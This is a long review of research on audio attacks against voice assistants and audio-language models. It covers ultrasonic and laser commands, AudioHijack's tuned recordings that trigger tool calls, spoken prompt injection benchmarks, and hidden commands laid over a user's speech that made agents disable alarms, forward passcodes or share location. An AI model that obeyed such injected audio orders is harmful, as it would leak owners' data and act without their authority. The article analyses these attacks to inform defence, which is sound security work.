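In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) looked for an inaudible attack that would work from a distance. According to them, earlier inaudible attacks required the attacker to be close to the victim, while remote attacks used sounds that people could hear. Their sound clip is pitched near the upper limit of human hearing, so an ordinary loudspeaker can play it and it can be sent over the internet. The project's page, *NUIT*, lists Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana as targets. The clip can attack the assistant on the device that plays it or on another of the victim's devices.

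Gizmodo reported that such commands could make calls, unlock doors, disable alarms and read text messages. This is a journalist's list of possible actions, so it is weaker evidence than the counted trials on the Echo. The clip has to travel from a loudspeaker to a microphone, so headphones should stop it.

### What stood in the way, and how companies responded

Several of the limits that researchers ran into already existed when they did their tests, so their research can't be credited with all of them. Siri, for example, was checking for the owner's voice by 2017. Two years later, *Light Commands* studied these limits in some detail and found gaps in most of them.

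Voice recognition was on by default on phones and tablets, but Apple and Google applied it only to the wake phrase. A phone trained on a woman's voice carried out a command spoken by a man if the wake phrase was in her voice. The team did not need a recording of her, because among 18 English voices from an online speech service, it found one that passed for the owner on each of the four phones and tablets it tried.

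Voice recognition on smart speakers was off by default and mainly served to personalise answers for household members. When it was on, Google and Alexa speakers refused purchases by unfamiliar voices but still let them unlock doors. Sugawara and colleagues suspected that the speakers blocked purchases because they could not determine which account to bill.

Siri and the Alexa phone app required the user to unlock the phone before commands such as opening the front door or turning off a home alarm. This rule is stronger than voice recognition because sound alone cannot satisfy it. But speakers, cameras and thermostats have no lock screen, so they relied on a spoken PIN. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts and then sent the user to the phone app. Anyone within earshot can also learn a spoken PIN.

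An attacker who can put sound into the microphone can also try to pass voice checks and supply spoken PINs and confirmations. But unlocking a phone or opening an app requires the owner's hands or face.

Before publishing, Sugawara and colleagues reported their findings to Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Ford, Tesla, August and Analog Devices, a large supplier of microphones. They agreed with the companies to publish in November 2019. Every device the team tested had several microphones and the laser hit only one, so a mismatch between the signals could have helped reveal the attack, but at that point none of the devices required the signals to match before acting.

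Amazon's response to *Alexa versus Alexa* is the best documented. The researchers reported three flaws in January 2021: the speaker responded to its own audio, a trick could keep the volume up, and a malicious skill could stay open for over an hour. Amazon rated the report as medium severity and discussed possible fixes with the team in February. In November all three flaws were still unfixed, and Amazon was aiming to fix them in December. The researchers finished their account before then, so it does not show whether Amazon met that date.

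The Echo's one apparent defence against repeated attacks was that it stopped recognising some recordings after the team had played them many times in a row. The recordings worked again after a few minutes of inactivity.

### Use outside research

Television broadcasts have set off people's devices. Gillin (2018), in an article for IBM, mentioned stunts by the cartoon *South Park* and by Burger King, whose 2017 television advertisement addressed viewers' Google speakers. Viewers could hear these commands, so they could work out why a speaker had answered. The stunts show that a device may act on a voice from a television and that one broadcast can reach many homes, but they are not evidence that anyone has hidden a command in a broadcast.

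The covert commands in this history came from researchers, who attacked their own equipment or had the agreement of the people involved. It is much harder to find out whether criminals have done the same, because a sound played in someone's home is gone a few seconds later. A related trick is easier to investigate because it uses Alexa skills, which are in a public store where anyone can examine them. Attackers can give a malicious skill a name that sounds like a popular one, so that Alexa opens the wrong skill. Esposito and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 90,000 skills that found no systematic use of this trick.

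Even if attackers were using hidden commands, there might be few reports of them. The victim may find an unexplained call or a missing calendar entry, but the device will have recorded an ordinary request under the victim's own account. Alexa kept a log of the commands it recognised, and Amazon stored recordings of them by default. An owner who checked the log could find the false command, but few people have a reason to check. Amazon could search many customers' recordings at once, but outside researchers cannot.

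People also tend to assume the assistant is malfunctioning. The volunteers who were unknowingly talking to a malicious skill thought its odd replies were caused by a bug, and said Alexa often gave them strange answers anyway. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried such attacks.

A better reason to think such attacks were rare in those years is that most methods required someone to hide equipment under a table, aim a laser or get within a few metres of the device, usually for one victim at a time. A criminal who wanted passcodes could send fake text messages to thousands of people with less effort and less risk of being seen. Attacks that arrive over the internet, such as the radio app or the near-ultrasonic clip, weaken that argument because the attacker doesn't have to be nearby.

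## Can a doctored recording make an assistant misuse its tools?

Doctored recordings have made assistants misuse their tools in tests where the attacker had the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues presented such an attack, called AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Francisco in May 2026. Their recordings made three audio-language models search the web, download files and email out calendar entries, and most attempts succeeded. In the calendar test, a single recording triggered two steps, and the second used the result of the first.

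The tests covered less than many news reports suggested. The researchers fed files straight to the models and played nothing in a room.

### Where the idea came from

AudioHijack builds on *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), in which Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues tested sound attacks on PandaGPT, an open model. Adding a spoken command to a recording did not work. They then used the model's parameters to alter a recording until PandaGPT gave the response they wanted when a user asked it to describe the sound. In one example, it replied with a phishing message.

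An altered recording can also plant an instruction that lasts beyond one reply. Chatbots pass the earlier turns of a conversation back to the model with every new question. If the recording makes the model state an instruction in its first response, that instruction stays in the history as the model's own words, and the model tends to follow it in later answers. One recording got PandaGPT to bring up Italy in its responses this way.

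These were a handful of examples without success rates. Neither model had tools, the researchers put no limit on how much they changed the sound, and the user could read the planted instruction in the first reply. The 2026 work uses the same method of altering sound to get the model to write the attacker's words itself.

### How Chen and colleagues tested it

In Chen and colleagues' study, the attacker can alter only a recording. The attack is designed to make the model include the attacker's chosen words in its response, whatever the user asked, and then act on them as if they came from the user. The alteration is also designed to sound like ordinary room echo.

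The team ran it on 13 models with published parameters, ranging from 2 billion parameters (Gemma-3n) to 9 billion (GLM-4-Voice). They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to be unable to process the recording;
- refusing a harmless request;
- giving false information;
- passing on a malicious link;
- taking on a different identity;
- calling tools that the user had not asked for.

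For each model and each planned response, the team altered a 15-second recording using 100 sample requests, then tested it with 100 new ones. Some users typed their request and others spoke it. Each success rate therefore shows how reliably one recording works across many requests, and is weaker evidence of how often another recording would work. Both sets of requests came from the same two collections of test questions, so a real user's request might differ more from the samples than the test requests did.

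Recordings worked much more often when they were tuned to many requests. On one model, those tuned to a single request worked in only 18% to 65% of trials with other requests, depending on the misbehaviour, while those tuned to many worked in more than 77%.

For the five kinds of misbehaviour that did not involve tools, three other language models judged whether the response showed the intended behaviour. Average success across the 13 models was between 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the misbehaviour. SpeechGPT, which has a short list of sound entries, was the exception at 0.15 to 0.42. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes gave the false information and then corrected it in a later reply.

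### Searching, downloading and emailing

Three of the models, Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, could call tools. Each had four functions, for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending an email. A trial counted as a success only if the model called the right function with the right values in a valid format.

The planted response was either a structured tool call or an ordinary sentence. The calendar task used only sentences, because the attacker doesn't know what is in the calendar and so can't write the email in advance.

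| Task | Planted response | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Structured call | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Search the web | Sentence | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Download a file | Structured call | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Download a file | Sentence | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| List the calendar, then email it | Sentence | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Across the three models, the average success rate ranged from 79% on the calendar task to 96% on the web search with a structured call. The abstract gives this range as the result for all 13 models and all six kinds of misbehaviour, but both figures come from the tool tests on three models.

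Voxtral-Mini's 0.59 on the calendar task is a product of the three conditions:

success = (calls made) × (calls in valid format) × (valid calls that ran correctly)

0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59

The model made the tool calls in 63% of trials. Of those calls, 97% had a valid format, and 96% of the valid ones ran as the attacker intended. At those rates, the attack would have succeeded in 93% of trials if the model had always made the calls, so nearly all the failures were trials in which it didn't.

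The planted sentence appeared in 89% of Voxtral-Mini's responses, but the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, and the trial then ended without a leak. In real use, the owner could refuse at that point. This gives some protection, but asking was left to the model, and in most trials it sent the email without confirmation.

It is unclear whether a victim would notice the response. AudioHijack disguises the change to the recording, but the planted words still appear in the model's output. Software normally intercepts a structured tool call, so the user may never see it, but an ordinary sentence could appear on the screen or be read aloud. The team scored only the text of the responses and did not test whether users would find them odd.

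The attack was less reliable in longer recordings. When the team altered a 15-second stretch, success on the smallest model fell from 0.97 in a one-minute clip to 0.58 in a ten-minute clip. Doubling the altered stretch brought it back to 0.89. In this test, the team was trying to make the model claim it could not process the sound, which is simpler than triggering a tool call. Ten minutes was also the longest clip their hardware could handle, so nobody has shown a tool call from a recording as long as a typical podcast or meeting.

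The other factor was how much randomness the model uses to choose its words, which developers can set. The attacks succeeded less often as the randomness rose, and their success fell fastest for phishing links and tool calls. This makes sense because both have to be exact.

### Tests on Microsoft and Mistral services

The team next tested three commercial services: Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft's Azure, and Mistral AI's Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small. It made the recordings using the published versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, then sent them to the services through their official APIs.

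| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be unable to process the sound | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| False information | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Malicious link | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Different identity | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Tool misuse | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

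Voxtral-Small was the hardest target. It has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini, so an altered recording should reach its language model in much the same form. But that language model is different, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. The team had tuned the recordings to the smaller model's responses, and only part of the effect carried over. Links were affected most, probably because a single wrong character breaks them. Tool misuse still succeeded in 41% of trials.

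These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the team sent the services only cases that had already worked on its own copies, 50 for each kind of misbehaviour. On its own copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, the attack had succeeded 85% of the time on average across the five tool tests. If the failed cases would also have failed on Microsoft's service, the 0.58 rate would drop to roughly 0.50. With only 50 cases, the gap between 0.58 and 0.65 could easily be chance.

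The attacker also knew which tools the assistant had, because the team gave the services the same four functions as its local models, under the same names. The team did not know exactly how the services presented those functions to the model. Someone attacking a stranger's assistant would first have to learn which functions it has, which is probably easy for a product anyone can buy and harder for an agent its owner set up at home.

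The team reported the problem to both companies. Microsoft replied that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that developers can add further layers of protection, according to Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*. That description is fair, since Chen and colleagues list finished products and devices as untested. But the result still applies to a developer who connects one of these models to an email account without adding protection, because that is the arrangement the team attacked.

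### What the headlines left out

Every successful recording was made using the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. The study used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only to judge other models' responses, so it gives no success rate for ChatGPT or Gemini. Liu and colleagues, whose own attack uses live sound and needs no access to parameters, also call AudioHijack a white-box attack, meaning one that relies on such access.

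The study also used no loudspeakers, so it does not show whether the imitation echo still works when a room adds real echo. The results apply best when a user uploads a file or an agent fetches one. They are less certain to apply to online meetings, where sound goes from computer to computer without a loudspeaker but the meeting software usually compresses it. The results do not show that a podcast playing in a kitchen can control a nearby smart speaker.

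The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is based on calculations, since no listeners took part. The difference between the altered recordings and comparison versions with natural echo was at least 28.6 decibels quieter than the sound itself, or at most about one twenty-seventh of its amplitude. On a computed estimate of how people would rate its quality, with a maximum of about 4.5, altered speech scored 3.16, while the better of two conventional methods scored 2.23.

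That is a clear improvement, but the speech score is well below the maximum, so the alteration may leave an audible trace besides the echo. A listening test would be better evidence.

Press coverage left out much of this. La Nación's *Así funciona AudioHijack, capaz de tomar el control de tu IA* describes a microphone picking up the sound and passing it to a chatbot such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Siri. The team tested none of these chatbots and used no microphone. The article's introduction also says that the commands use frequencies people can't hear, which confuses AudioHijack with the ultrasonic attacks of 2017.

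Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026) says attacks built on open models transfer easily to commercial systems, but the measured rates for tool misuse, 0.41 to 0.65, were all within the same model families. Futurism opens with smart speakers, private photos and bank accounts, but explains that the attackers needed the model's parameters. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), says the signals can hijack smart speakers, though the OECD labels that summary as AI-generated.

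Several reports repeated Chen's remark that it takes half an hour to make a signal. In the study's test of longer clips, a one-minute clip took 32 minutes to make on the smallest of the 13 models, and a ten-minute clip took 107 minutes. Neither time is long enough to deter an attacker.

### Plain speech in a recording

An attacker without access to a model's parameters can still add an ordinary spoken instruction to a recording and hope that the model obeys it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models using synthetic voices. In the most relevant of its four experiments, the user typed a question about a recorded passage, and the attacker's voice in the recording asked a different one. For example, the user might ask about the limitations of a piece of software while the voice asked about its strengths.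 The attack succeeded if the model answered the voice.

GPT-4o-audio-preview resisted 3% of the spoken instructions, Qwen2-Audio 10%, SALMONN 48%, Qwen-omni-turbo 92% and Phi-4-Multimodal 94%. Models that scored better on general tests of instruction-following tended to resist less, though five models are too few to establish a trend. Most models resisted more when the attacker's speech was faster.

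The injected questions were harmless and the models had no tools, so these figures measure confusion about whose question to answer, not rates of data theft. A model might also resist because it is bad at following spoken instructions in general. *Do What I Say* (2026), which compares spoken with written instructions, found that Microsoft's Phi sometimes failed badly when the instruction was spoken. Its word error rate on a transcription task went above 100%, meaning it made more errors than there were words to transcribe, although with written instructions it performed about as well as Qwen. Phi-4-Multimodal's 94% may therefore be partly due to this weakness.

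In *Render Before Reading* (September 2026), Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested whether injected orders could make models misuse tools, giving the models the same orders in text and in synthetic speech. The user asked for a summary of an article, code snippet, résumé or email, and answers to three questions about it. An order in the middle of the document called for something unrelated, such as retrieving a password, transferring money or sending an email. An attack counted as successful if the model called the matching function, even with the wrong details. The researchers made 392 attempts per model in each format.

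GPT-Audio-Mini followed the attacker's order in 27.3% of attempts (107) when it was text and 1.3% (5) when it was speech. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rate fell from 50.5% (198) to 15.8% (62). The gap for Qwen is probably wider, because its provider's interface blocked one of the seven types of written attack before it reached the model. With the spoken document, the two models still completed the user's task in 91.3% and 93.4% of the attacked cases, so failure to understand the speech does not explain the drop.

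The researchers attribute the gap to training, in which models learn to follow instructions mostly from written examples, while speech appears mainly as material to transcribe. Their evidence comes from a parallel experiment with orders written inside images. Before instruction training, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 followed 2.4% of injected orders in text and none in images. Afterwards it followed 69.0% in text and 4.8% in images. When the researchers trained three other models on harmless instructions delivered as images, the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. They did not repeat that training with sound, and they call the audio comparison a proof of concept.

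Experiments with conflicting inputs also support the training explanation, but only indirectly, because they used false descriptions instead of orders. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave models a recording with a written description that contradicted it. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on questions about the sound fell from 87.5% to 1.5%, even though the prompt warned that the description might be wrong. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) calls this tendency to favor text over audio "text dominance".

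### Why weak spoken orders and strong doctored recordings are compatible

AudioHijack succeeded in most trials, even against models that ignore spoken orders in a recording. The contrast is clearest for Phi-4-Multimodal, which resisted 94% of Hou and colleagues' spoken instructions but misused tools in 78% to 92% of trials with Chen and colleagues' recordings. Hou and colleagues counted answers to a rival question, while Chen and colleagues counted tool calls, but this difference in scoring is unlikely to explain such a large gap on its own.

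The likely reason is that the two attacks act at different points. A spoken order reaches the model as part of the recording, and the model's training determines how much weight it gives such orders. An AudioHijack recording need not contain a spoken order. The attacker tunes the sound until the model writes the instruction or the tool call. The attacker's words are then text in the model's own response, and these models follow text most readily. The 2023 experiment on PandaGPT fits this account, since a spoken order failed there and a tuned recording worked.

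So the preference for text is poor protection against an attacker who has the model's parameters. It does help against one who can only add a voice to a recording, at least when the user types the request. In a spoken conversation, the user's request is also sound, so a model that gives speech less weight also gives the user less weight. Developers of voice assistants have to train their models to follow spoken instructions, and if sound behaves like images in this respect, that training will make injected speech more effective. GPT-4o-audio-preview may be an early example, since it resisted almost none of the spoken instructions even when the user typed.

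## Can sound in the room redirect an assistant while its owner is speaking?

In laboratory tests, it often can. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that when they laid a hidden command over a user's spoken request, 11 models followed the command instead of the request in 49.37% of trials on average. The rate was 69.10% for Gemini 3 Pro, the newest Google model they tested.

Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see inside the model or control what the owner says, and can only add sound to the room. This attacker has less access to the model than AudioHijack's, who tunes a recording using the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. But the owner has already woken the assistant and is giving it instructions, so the attacker's command needs no wake word, and the phone is probably unlocked.

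Xu and colleagues describe newer voice systems that keep listening while they speak, so an attacker could add sound during the assistant's answers as well as the owner's requests.

### How the test worked

Liu and colleagues assembled 200 pairs of instructions, each pairing a harmless instruction with a malicious one, across eight kinds of task, including home control, banking, navigation and software development. They converted both instructions to speech with a synthesiser, disguised the malicious one in ten ways and laid it over the harmless one. Their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, contains 2,160 attack samples.

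The attack works only if the model makes out the order beneath the owner's voice and then treats it as an instruction. To help the model hear the disguised orders, the team made them louder, reasoning that unintelligible sound can be somewhat louder before it becomes obvious. They also squeezed the orders into the time when the user was speaking. To get the model to obey, they opened each order with a phrase that imitated a system message or suggested that a new task had begun. Average success rates for the six openings ranged from 19.72% to 60.79%, which suggests that many models accept a spoken claim about the state of a task without any way to check it.

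Each model ran in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The sandbox offered more than 50 simulated tools and recorded which ones the model called. In one case, the user asked for more air conditioning, and the agent switched off the burglar alarm. In another, the user asked to add a meeting to the calendar, and the agent started forwarding text messages that contained one-time passcodes.

Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether each attack had succeeded by comparing the tested model's response with its response when nobody interfered. This judge can make mistakes. The team also warns that a simulated tool call does not prove that a real product would take the same action.

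### Which disguises worked

The rates below are averages over the 11 models. With no hidden order, the models completed about 76% of the users' requests.

| How the team disguised the order | Model followed the hidden order | Model completed the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic, too high to hear | 81.6% | 11.6% |
| Distorted into pulses | 75.5% | 18.3% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 17.1% |
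| Very high-pitched | 70.6% | 34.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 27.8% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 18.1% |
| Speeded up | 42.3% | 27.1% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33.0% | 33.1% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.6% | 42.2% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 22.6% |

The 81.6% figure for ultrasonic commands is good evidence that models obey such a command once it reaches them, but much weaker evidence that a microphone in a room would deliver it. Ultrasound turns into speech only inside a microphone, and the team mixed these samples on a computer. The files therefore probably contained an imitation of the speech that a microphone would have recovered, which would make these commands among the clearest signals in the test.

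Whispered and frequency-inverted orders failed almost everywhere, probably because the owner's voice drowned out the whisper and the inversion destroyed the cues that distinguish words. Both still interfered with users' requests. Models obeyed only 5.8% of the whispered orders, but they completed only 22.6% of users' requests when there was a whisper in the background.

Across all ten disguises, the models completed the user's request in 25.22% of attacked trials. In at least a quarter of trials, they carried out neither the user's request nor the attacker's. An owner who asks for the weather and gets no forecast has a clue that something is wrong, but may blame a bug, like the volunteers who encountered the malicious Alexa skill.

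The attacker does not need precise timing. Attack success stayed level or rose as the hidden command overlapped more of the user's speech. But once the command covered more than three quarters of that speech, models often completed the user's own request in fewer than 20% of trials.

### Why a low attack rate can mean poor hearing

| Model | Followed hidden orders | Completed ordinary requests, no attack | Completed users' requests under attack |
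|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.10% | 93.00% | 41.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.70% | 82.00% | 36.80% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 56.40% | 79.50% | 26.40% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 55.55% | 82.00% | 26.30% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 53.05% | 87.50% | 20.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.50% | 65.50% | 23.20% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 49.60% | 83.00% | 29.30% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.10% | 93.50% | 34.60% |
| MiMo-Audio | 44.30% | 66.50% | 12.70% |
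| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 32.85% | 61.50% | 16.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.95% | 42.00% | 10.10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the fewest hidden commands, but it also completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that misunderstands much of what its owner says will also miss many hidden commands.

Flash-Lite's results for individual disguises support this explanation. It followed 64.5% of the ultrasonic orders and 63% of those in a foreign language, but only 4% of those with scrambled frequencies and 9.5% of the noise-like ones. Gemini 3 Pro followed 66% of the scrambled orders and 74% of the noise-like ones. So Flash-Lite readily followed a stranger's orders when the words were clear, and it probably did not follow the others because it could not recognize the words.

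Across the 11 models, those that completed more ordinary requests also tended to follow more hidden orders, with a correlation of 0.79, or 0.63 without Flash-Lite. The main exception is Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which was the best at ordinary requests but followed fewer hidden orders than average, so a model can understand speech well without being among the easiest to hijack.

Liu and colleagues suggest that better audio encoders make advanced models more sensitive to hidden orders. Their data cannot separate the effect of good hearing from that of readiness to follow instructions, because completing an ordinary request takes both. Hou and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better tend to resist injected speech less, which suggests that this readiness matters. When the added sound was only a noise such as running water, those models resisted slightly more than the others.

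Models that scored higher on a test of refusing harmful requests also resisted attacks better in every scenario Hou and colleagues tried. The study covered only five models, so this is weak evidence that safety training can offset some of the risk that comes with greater ability.

### Why a second voice can pass for the owner's

For a hidden command to work, the model must make out the words and then mistake them for the owner's. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this second step in *Still Between Us?*, using harmless interruptions. In their recordings, a user asks an assistant something and another person breaks in or adds a remark. Each of the five models they tested, including GPT-4o's audio version, handled fewer than a quarter of the interruptions the way the researchers thought it should.

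The researchers also picked out exchanges that one person could plausibly have said alone, and made a second version of each in a single voice. GPT-4o's answers to the two versions scored 0.93 on a measure of shared wording where 1 means identical, so the change of speaker made almost no difference.

Telling Qwen2.5-Omni that several people were present and how to handle the second speaker's remark raised its score only from 24% to 37%. Lee and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the model ignoring second remarks indiscriminately.

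Training the same model on recordings of identical words spoken in one voice and in two worked better, raising its score to 83%. On 100 recordings of real conversations, its score rose from 17% to 60%. The interrupters mostly cut in or waited for the user to finish instead of talking over the user throughout, so separating the voices in Liu and colleagues' samples may be harder.

Wang and colleagues give a definition of the security failure that fits both studies. Leaving out the context of the conversation, it is:

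P(ŝ, d̂, u) = 1 while P(s, d, u) = 0

Here u is the requested action, s is the actual speaker, d is whoever they were addressing, and ŝ and d̂ are the system's estimates of s and d. P is the rule for who may order what, with 1 meaning allowed and 0 meaning refused. The system fails when it allows an action that P would refuse given the true s and d. A model that mistakes two voices for one will always identify the speaker as the owner, so even a strict rule would allow the stranger's order.

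Whether the user's own request is speech or text probably matters too. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus followed 15.8% of the spoken orders in Zhang and colleagues' test, where the user's instructions were text. The three Qwen models in Liu and colleagues' test, where the user spoke, followed 45% to 56%. The models and the scoring also differed, so the form of the request may explain only part of the gap.

### From mixed files to a room

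Liu and colleagues also played their mixed recordings through a loudspeaker half a metre from a device, at several angles around it. On average, the attack succeeded in 69% of trials with the loudspeaker straight in front and 28% with it at 90 degrees. Some combinations of model and disguise still worked about half the time at 90 degrees. The physical test probably covered a different set of models from the benchmark, because 69% is higher than the benchmark's 49% average even though a room should make the attack harder.

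In the test, one loudspeaker played the user's request and the hidden command together. In real life, the owner would stay close to the phone while the attacker stood off to one side. Moving the loudspeaker weakened both voices, but moving an attacker would weaken only the attacker's, so success might fall faster with angle than it did in the test.

Distance also reduced success, particularly for the inaudible commands, but it had less effect on spoken commands in a foreign language. The team tried one of these spoken commands on three further models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and it worked in 10 of the 12 cases. Because there is only one result for each model at each distance, these tests show that the attack can work across a room but not how reliably.

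Such results are hard to compare with those of other studies. An October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues found that researchers use widely varying physical set-ups and are inconsistent in testing whether an attack carries over to another device or room.

### What 20 volunteers noticed

A hidden order is less useful to an attacker if the owner notices it. Liu and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40, all of whom had passed a hearing test. The volunteers used a Doubao AI Smartphone, and the user's request was always for the weather and a travel route. Meanwhile, the researchers played hidden orders without telling the volunteers when they would come or what form they would take. Each volunteer completed ten trials with each of three groups of disguises, for a total of 600 judgments.

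- Inaudible orders: few volunteers noticed anything and few understood the order. The phone carried out about 60% of these orders.
- Distorted orders, such as pulses: the phone often obeyed, but volunteers often noticed a strange noise.
- Orders in a dialect, in a foreign language or at high speed: volunteers might notice a voice, but they tended not to understand what it wanted.

Only the inaudible commands had both a good chance of success and a low chance of discovery, and the team used laboratory equipment to play them. An attacker with an ordinary loudspeaker would have to rely on background noise to cover distorted commands, or on the listener not knowing the language.

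The 600 judgments are weaker evidence than judgments from 600 different people would be, because each volunteer made 30 of them and one person's answers tend to be similar. The volunteers worked or studied in a laboratory that researches these attacks, which may have made them more alert than most owners. Older owners would probably notice the highest-pitched sounds even less than these volunteers did.

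The study provides little evidence about how often the phone would obey a dangerous order. The team took the hidden orders from its benchmark but, according to its ethics statement, used only harmless commands in the sessions.

### A phone that shared its location

Liu and colleagues also demonstrated a data leak on the Doubao phone. While the user asked about the weather and a travel route, the attacker played a barely audible, high-pitched command. The phone's assistant opened a navigation app, turned on live location sharing and texted the link to the attacker's phone.

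This single case on one device shows that a hidden command can make a commercial phone reveal its owner's location during a normal conversation, but it does not show how often the attack succeeds. The noise level is also unclear, because the paper describes the setting as a noisy office in one place and a quiet office in another. Noise affects the risk because it covers odd sounds but also makes a command harder for the phone to pick up.

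The researchers told the Doubao and Qwen teams about their findings before publishing. They do not claim that either company confirmed or fixed the problem.

### Noise that contains no words

The sound does not have to contain speech. In 2025, Sadasivan and colleagues played a few seconds of noise, tuned to make Qwen2-Audio write a chosen phrase, through an ordinary laptop's loudspeaker. They recorded it on a smartphone and gave the recording to the model.

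Noise that the team had not prepared for playback never worked. With some preparation, the model wrote the phrase in seven of ten trials, and with more preparation it did so in all ten. The replies differed because the model chooses its words partly at random, so these results are weak evidence about other rooms, loudspeakers or positions.

The chosen phrases included a wake phrase, a request to delete calendar events and a request to send money. All of them worked every time when the team fed the noise in as files. But the model had no tools, so it only wrote a sentence about deleting calendar events and no calendar changed. The attack also required access to the model's parameters, unlike Liu and colleagues' attack.

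The team told the model in its standing instructions to ignore background noise, then replayed the noise for the wake phrase. The noise still worked in all ten replies.

Nobody was speaking in those tests. In a separate experiment, the team added noise to recorded speech only to make the model misunderstand it. When they fed the model 2,000 short clips as audio files, it made about 55 errors per 100 words at the louder of two noise settings, compared with 21 under random noise of similar strength. Noise played through the air along with 25 speech clips also garbled the transcripts. The team therefore made the model write a chosen phrase when nobody was speaking and disrupted its transcription of speech, but did not show that noise could make it write a chosen phrase while someone was speaking.

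The played noise also stopped working after every change of sampling rate the team tried, and after a neural codec, a type of compression software, had encoded and decoded the recording. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that an attacker who expected such processing could prepare for it, as the team had prepared for playback.

### How newer models handle other people's voices

Newer models have since replaced those tested in these studies. Google has moved from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's audio models have moved from GPT-4o to GPT Audio 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2.1. No published study appears to have tested these newer models against hidden commands overlaid on a user's speech.

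The closest evidence comes from *MSI-Bench*, a benchmark of conversations with several people. Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on scripted scenes with synthetic voices and no attacker. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 66.8% of the English cases. Qwen2-Audio, the only model in Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments, passed 1.6%.

In one test, an unrelated remark between two people played while the assistant was answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered correctly in 86.5% of cases, GPT Realtime 2.1 in 83.6%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 74.9%, and Qwen3-Omni-30B, an open model, in 43.6%. The stronger models were generally harder to distract, the opposite of the pattern Liu and colleagues found. But the remarks were not instructions, so a model that ignored them may still follow a spoken command.

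The strongest models did less well at staying silent, which matters because an assistant that responds to speech meant for someone else is closer to acting on it. Xiong and colleagues cut some conversations off before anyone had addressed the assistant, so the right response was to say nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered anyway in 21.5% of cases, GPT Realtime 2.1 in 28.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%.

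In another set of cases, one person asked the assistant to do something that only another person in the room could approve. That person had approved it, refused it or not decided. GPT Realtime 2.1 got 86.5% of these cases right, Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.0%. Some of the failures may be refusals of approved requests, so the failure rates are not rates of unauthorised actions.

Even with clean transcripts that labelled each speaker, the strongest models, the two Gemini models, still failed 10% to 22% of the time on these authority cases and on others about keeping secrets from particular people. The labels helped the weaker open models much more, improving the Gemma and MiMo models by 21 to 44 percentage points. So the weaker models failed mainly because they confused who had said what, while the strongest often made the wrong decision even when they had identified the speakers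 correctly.

The benchmark also compared models with people at picking up a background voice while others talked over it. When the background voice was 8 decibels louder than the foreground, three hired listeners caught the important detail 98.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught it 62.5% of the time. When it was 8 decibels quieter, both caught it about 16% of the time. The listeners were trying to hear it, so an owner in the middle of a request would catch less. Even so, an attacker gains little by playing a plain spoken order quietly, because at a volume where attentive people usually miss the words, the best of these models usually misses them too.

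## How does an accepted command become a data leak or an open network?

A hidden command does little harm if the assistant that obeys it has nothing worth taking and no way to act. An attack ends in a data leak or a network opening only when five conditions hold:

1. The sound reaches the model in a form it can use.
2. The system treats it as an order from someone entitled to give one.
3. The system can reach something valuable, such as messages, a calendar, a door lock or a router.
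4. One of its tools can send data out or change who has access.
5. Neither the owner nor the software stops it.

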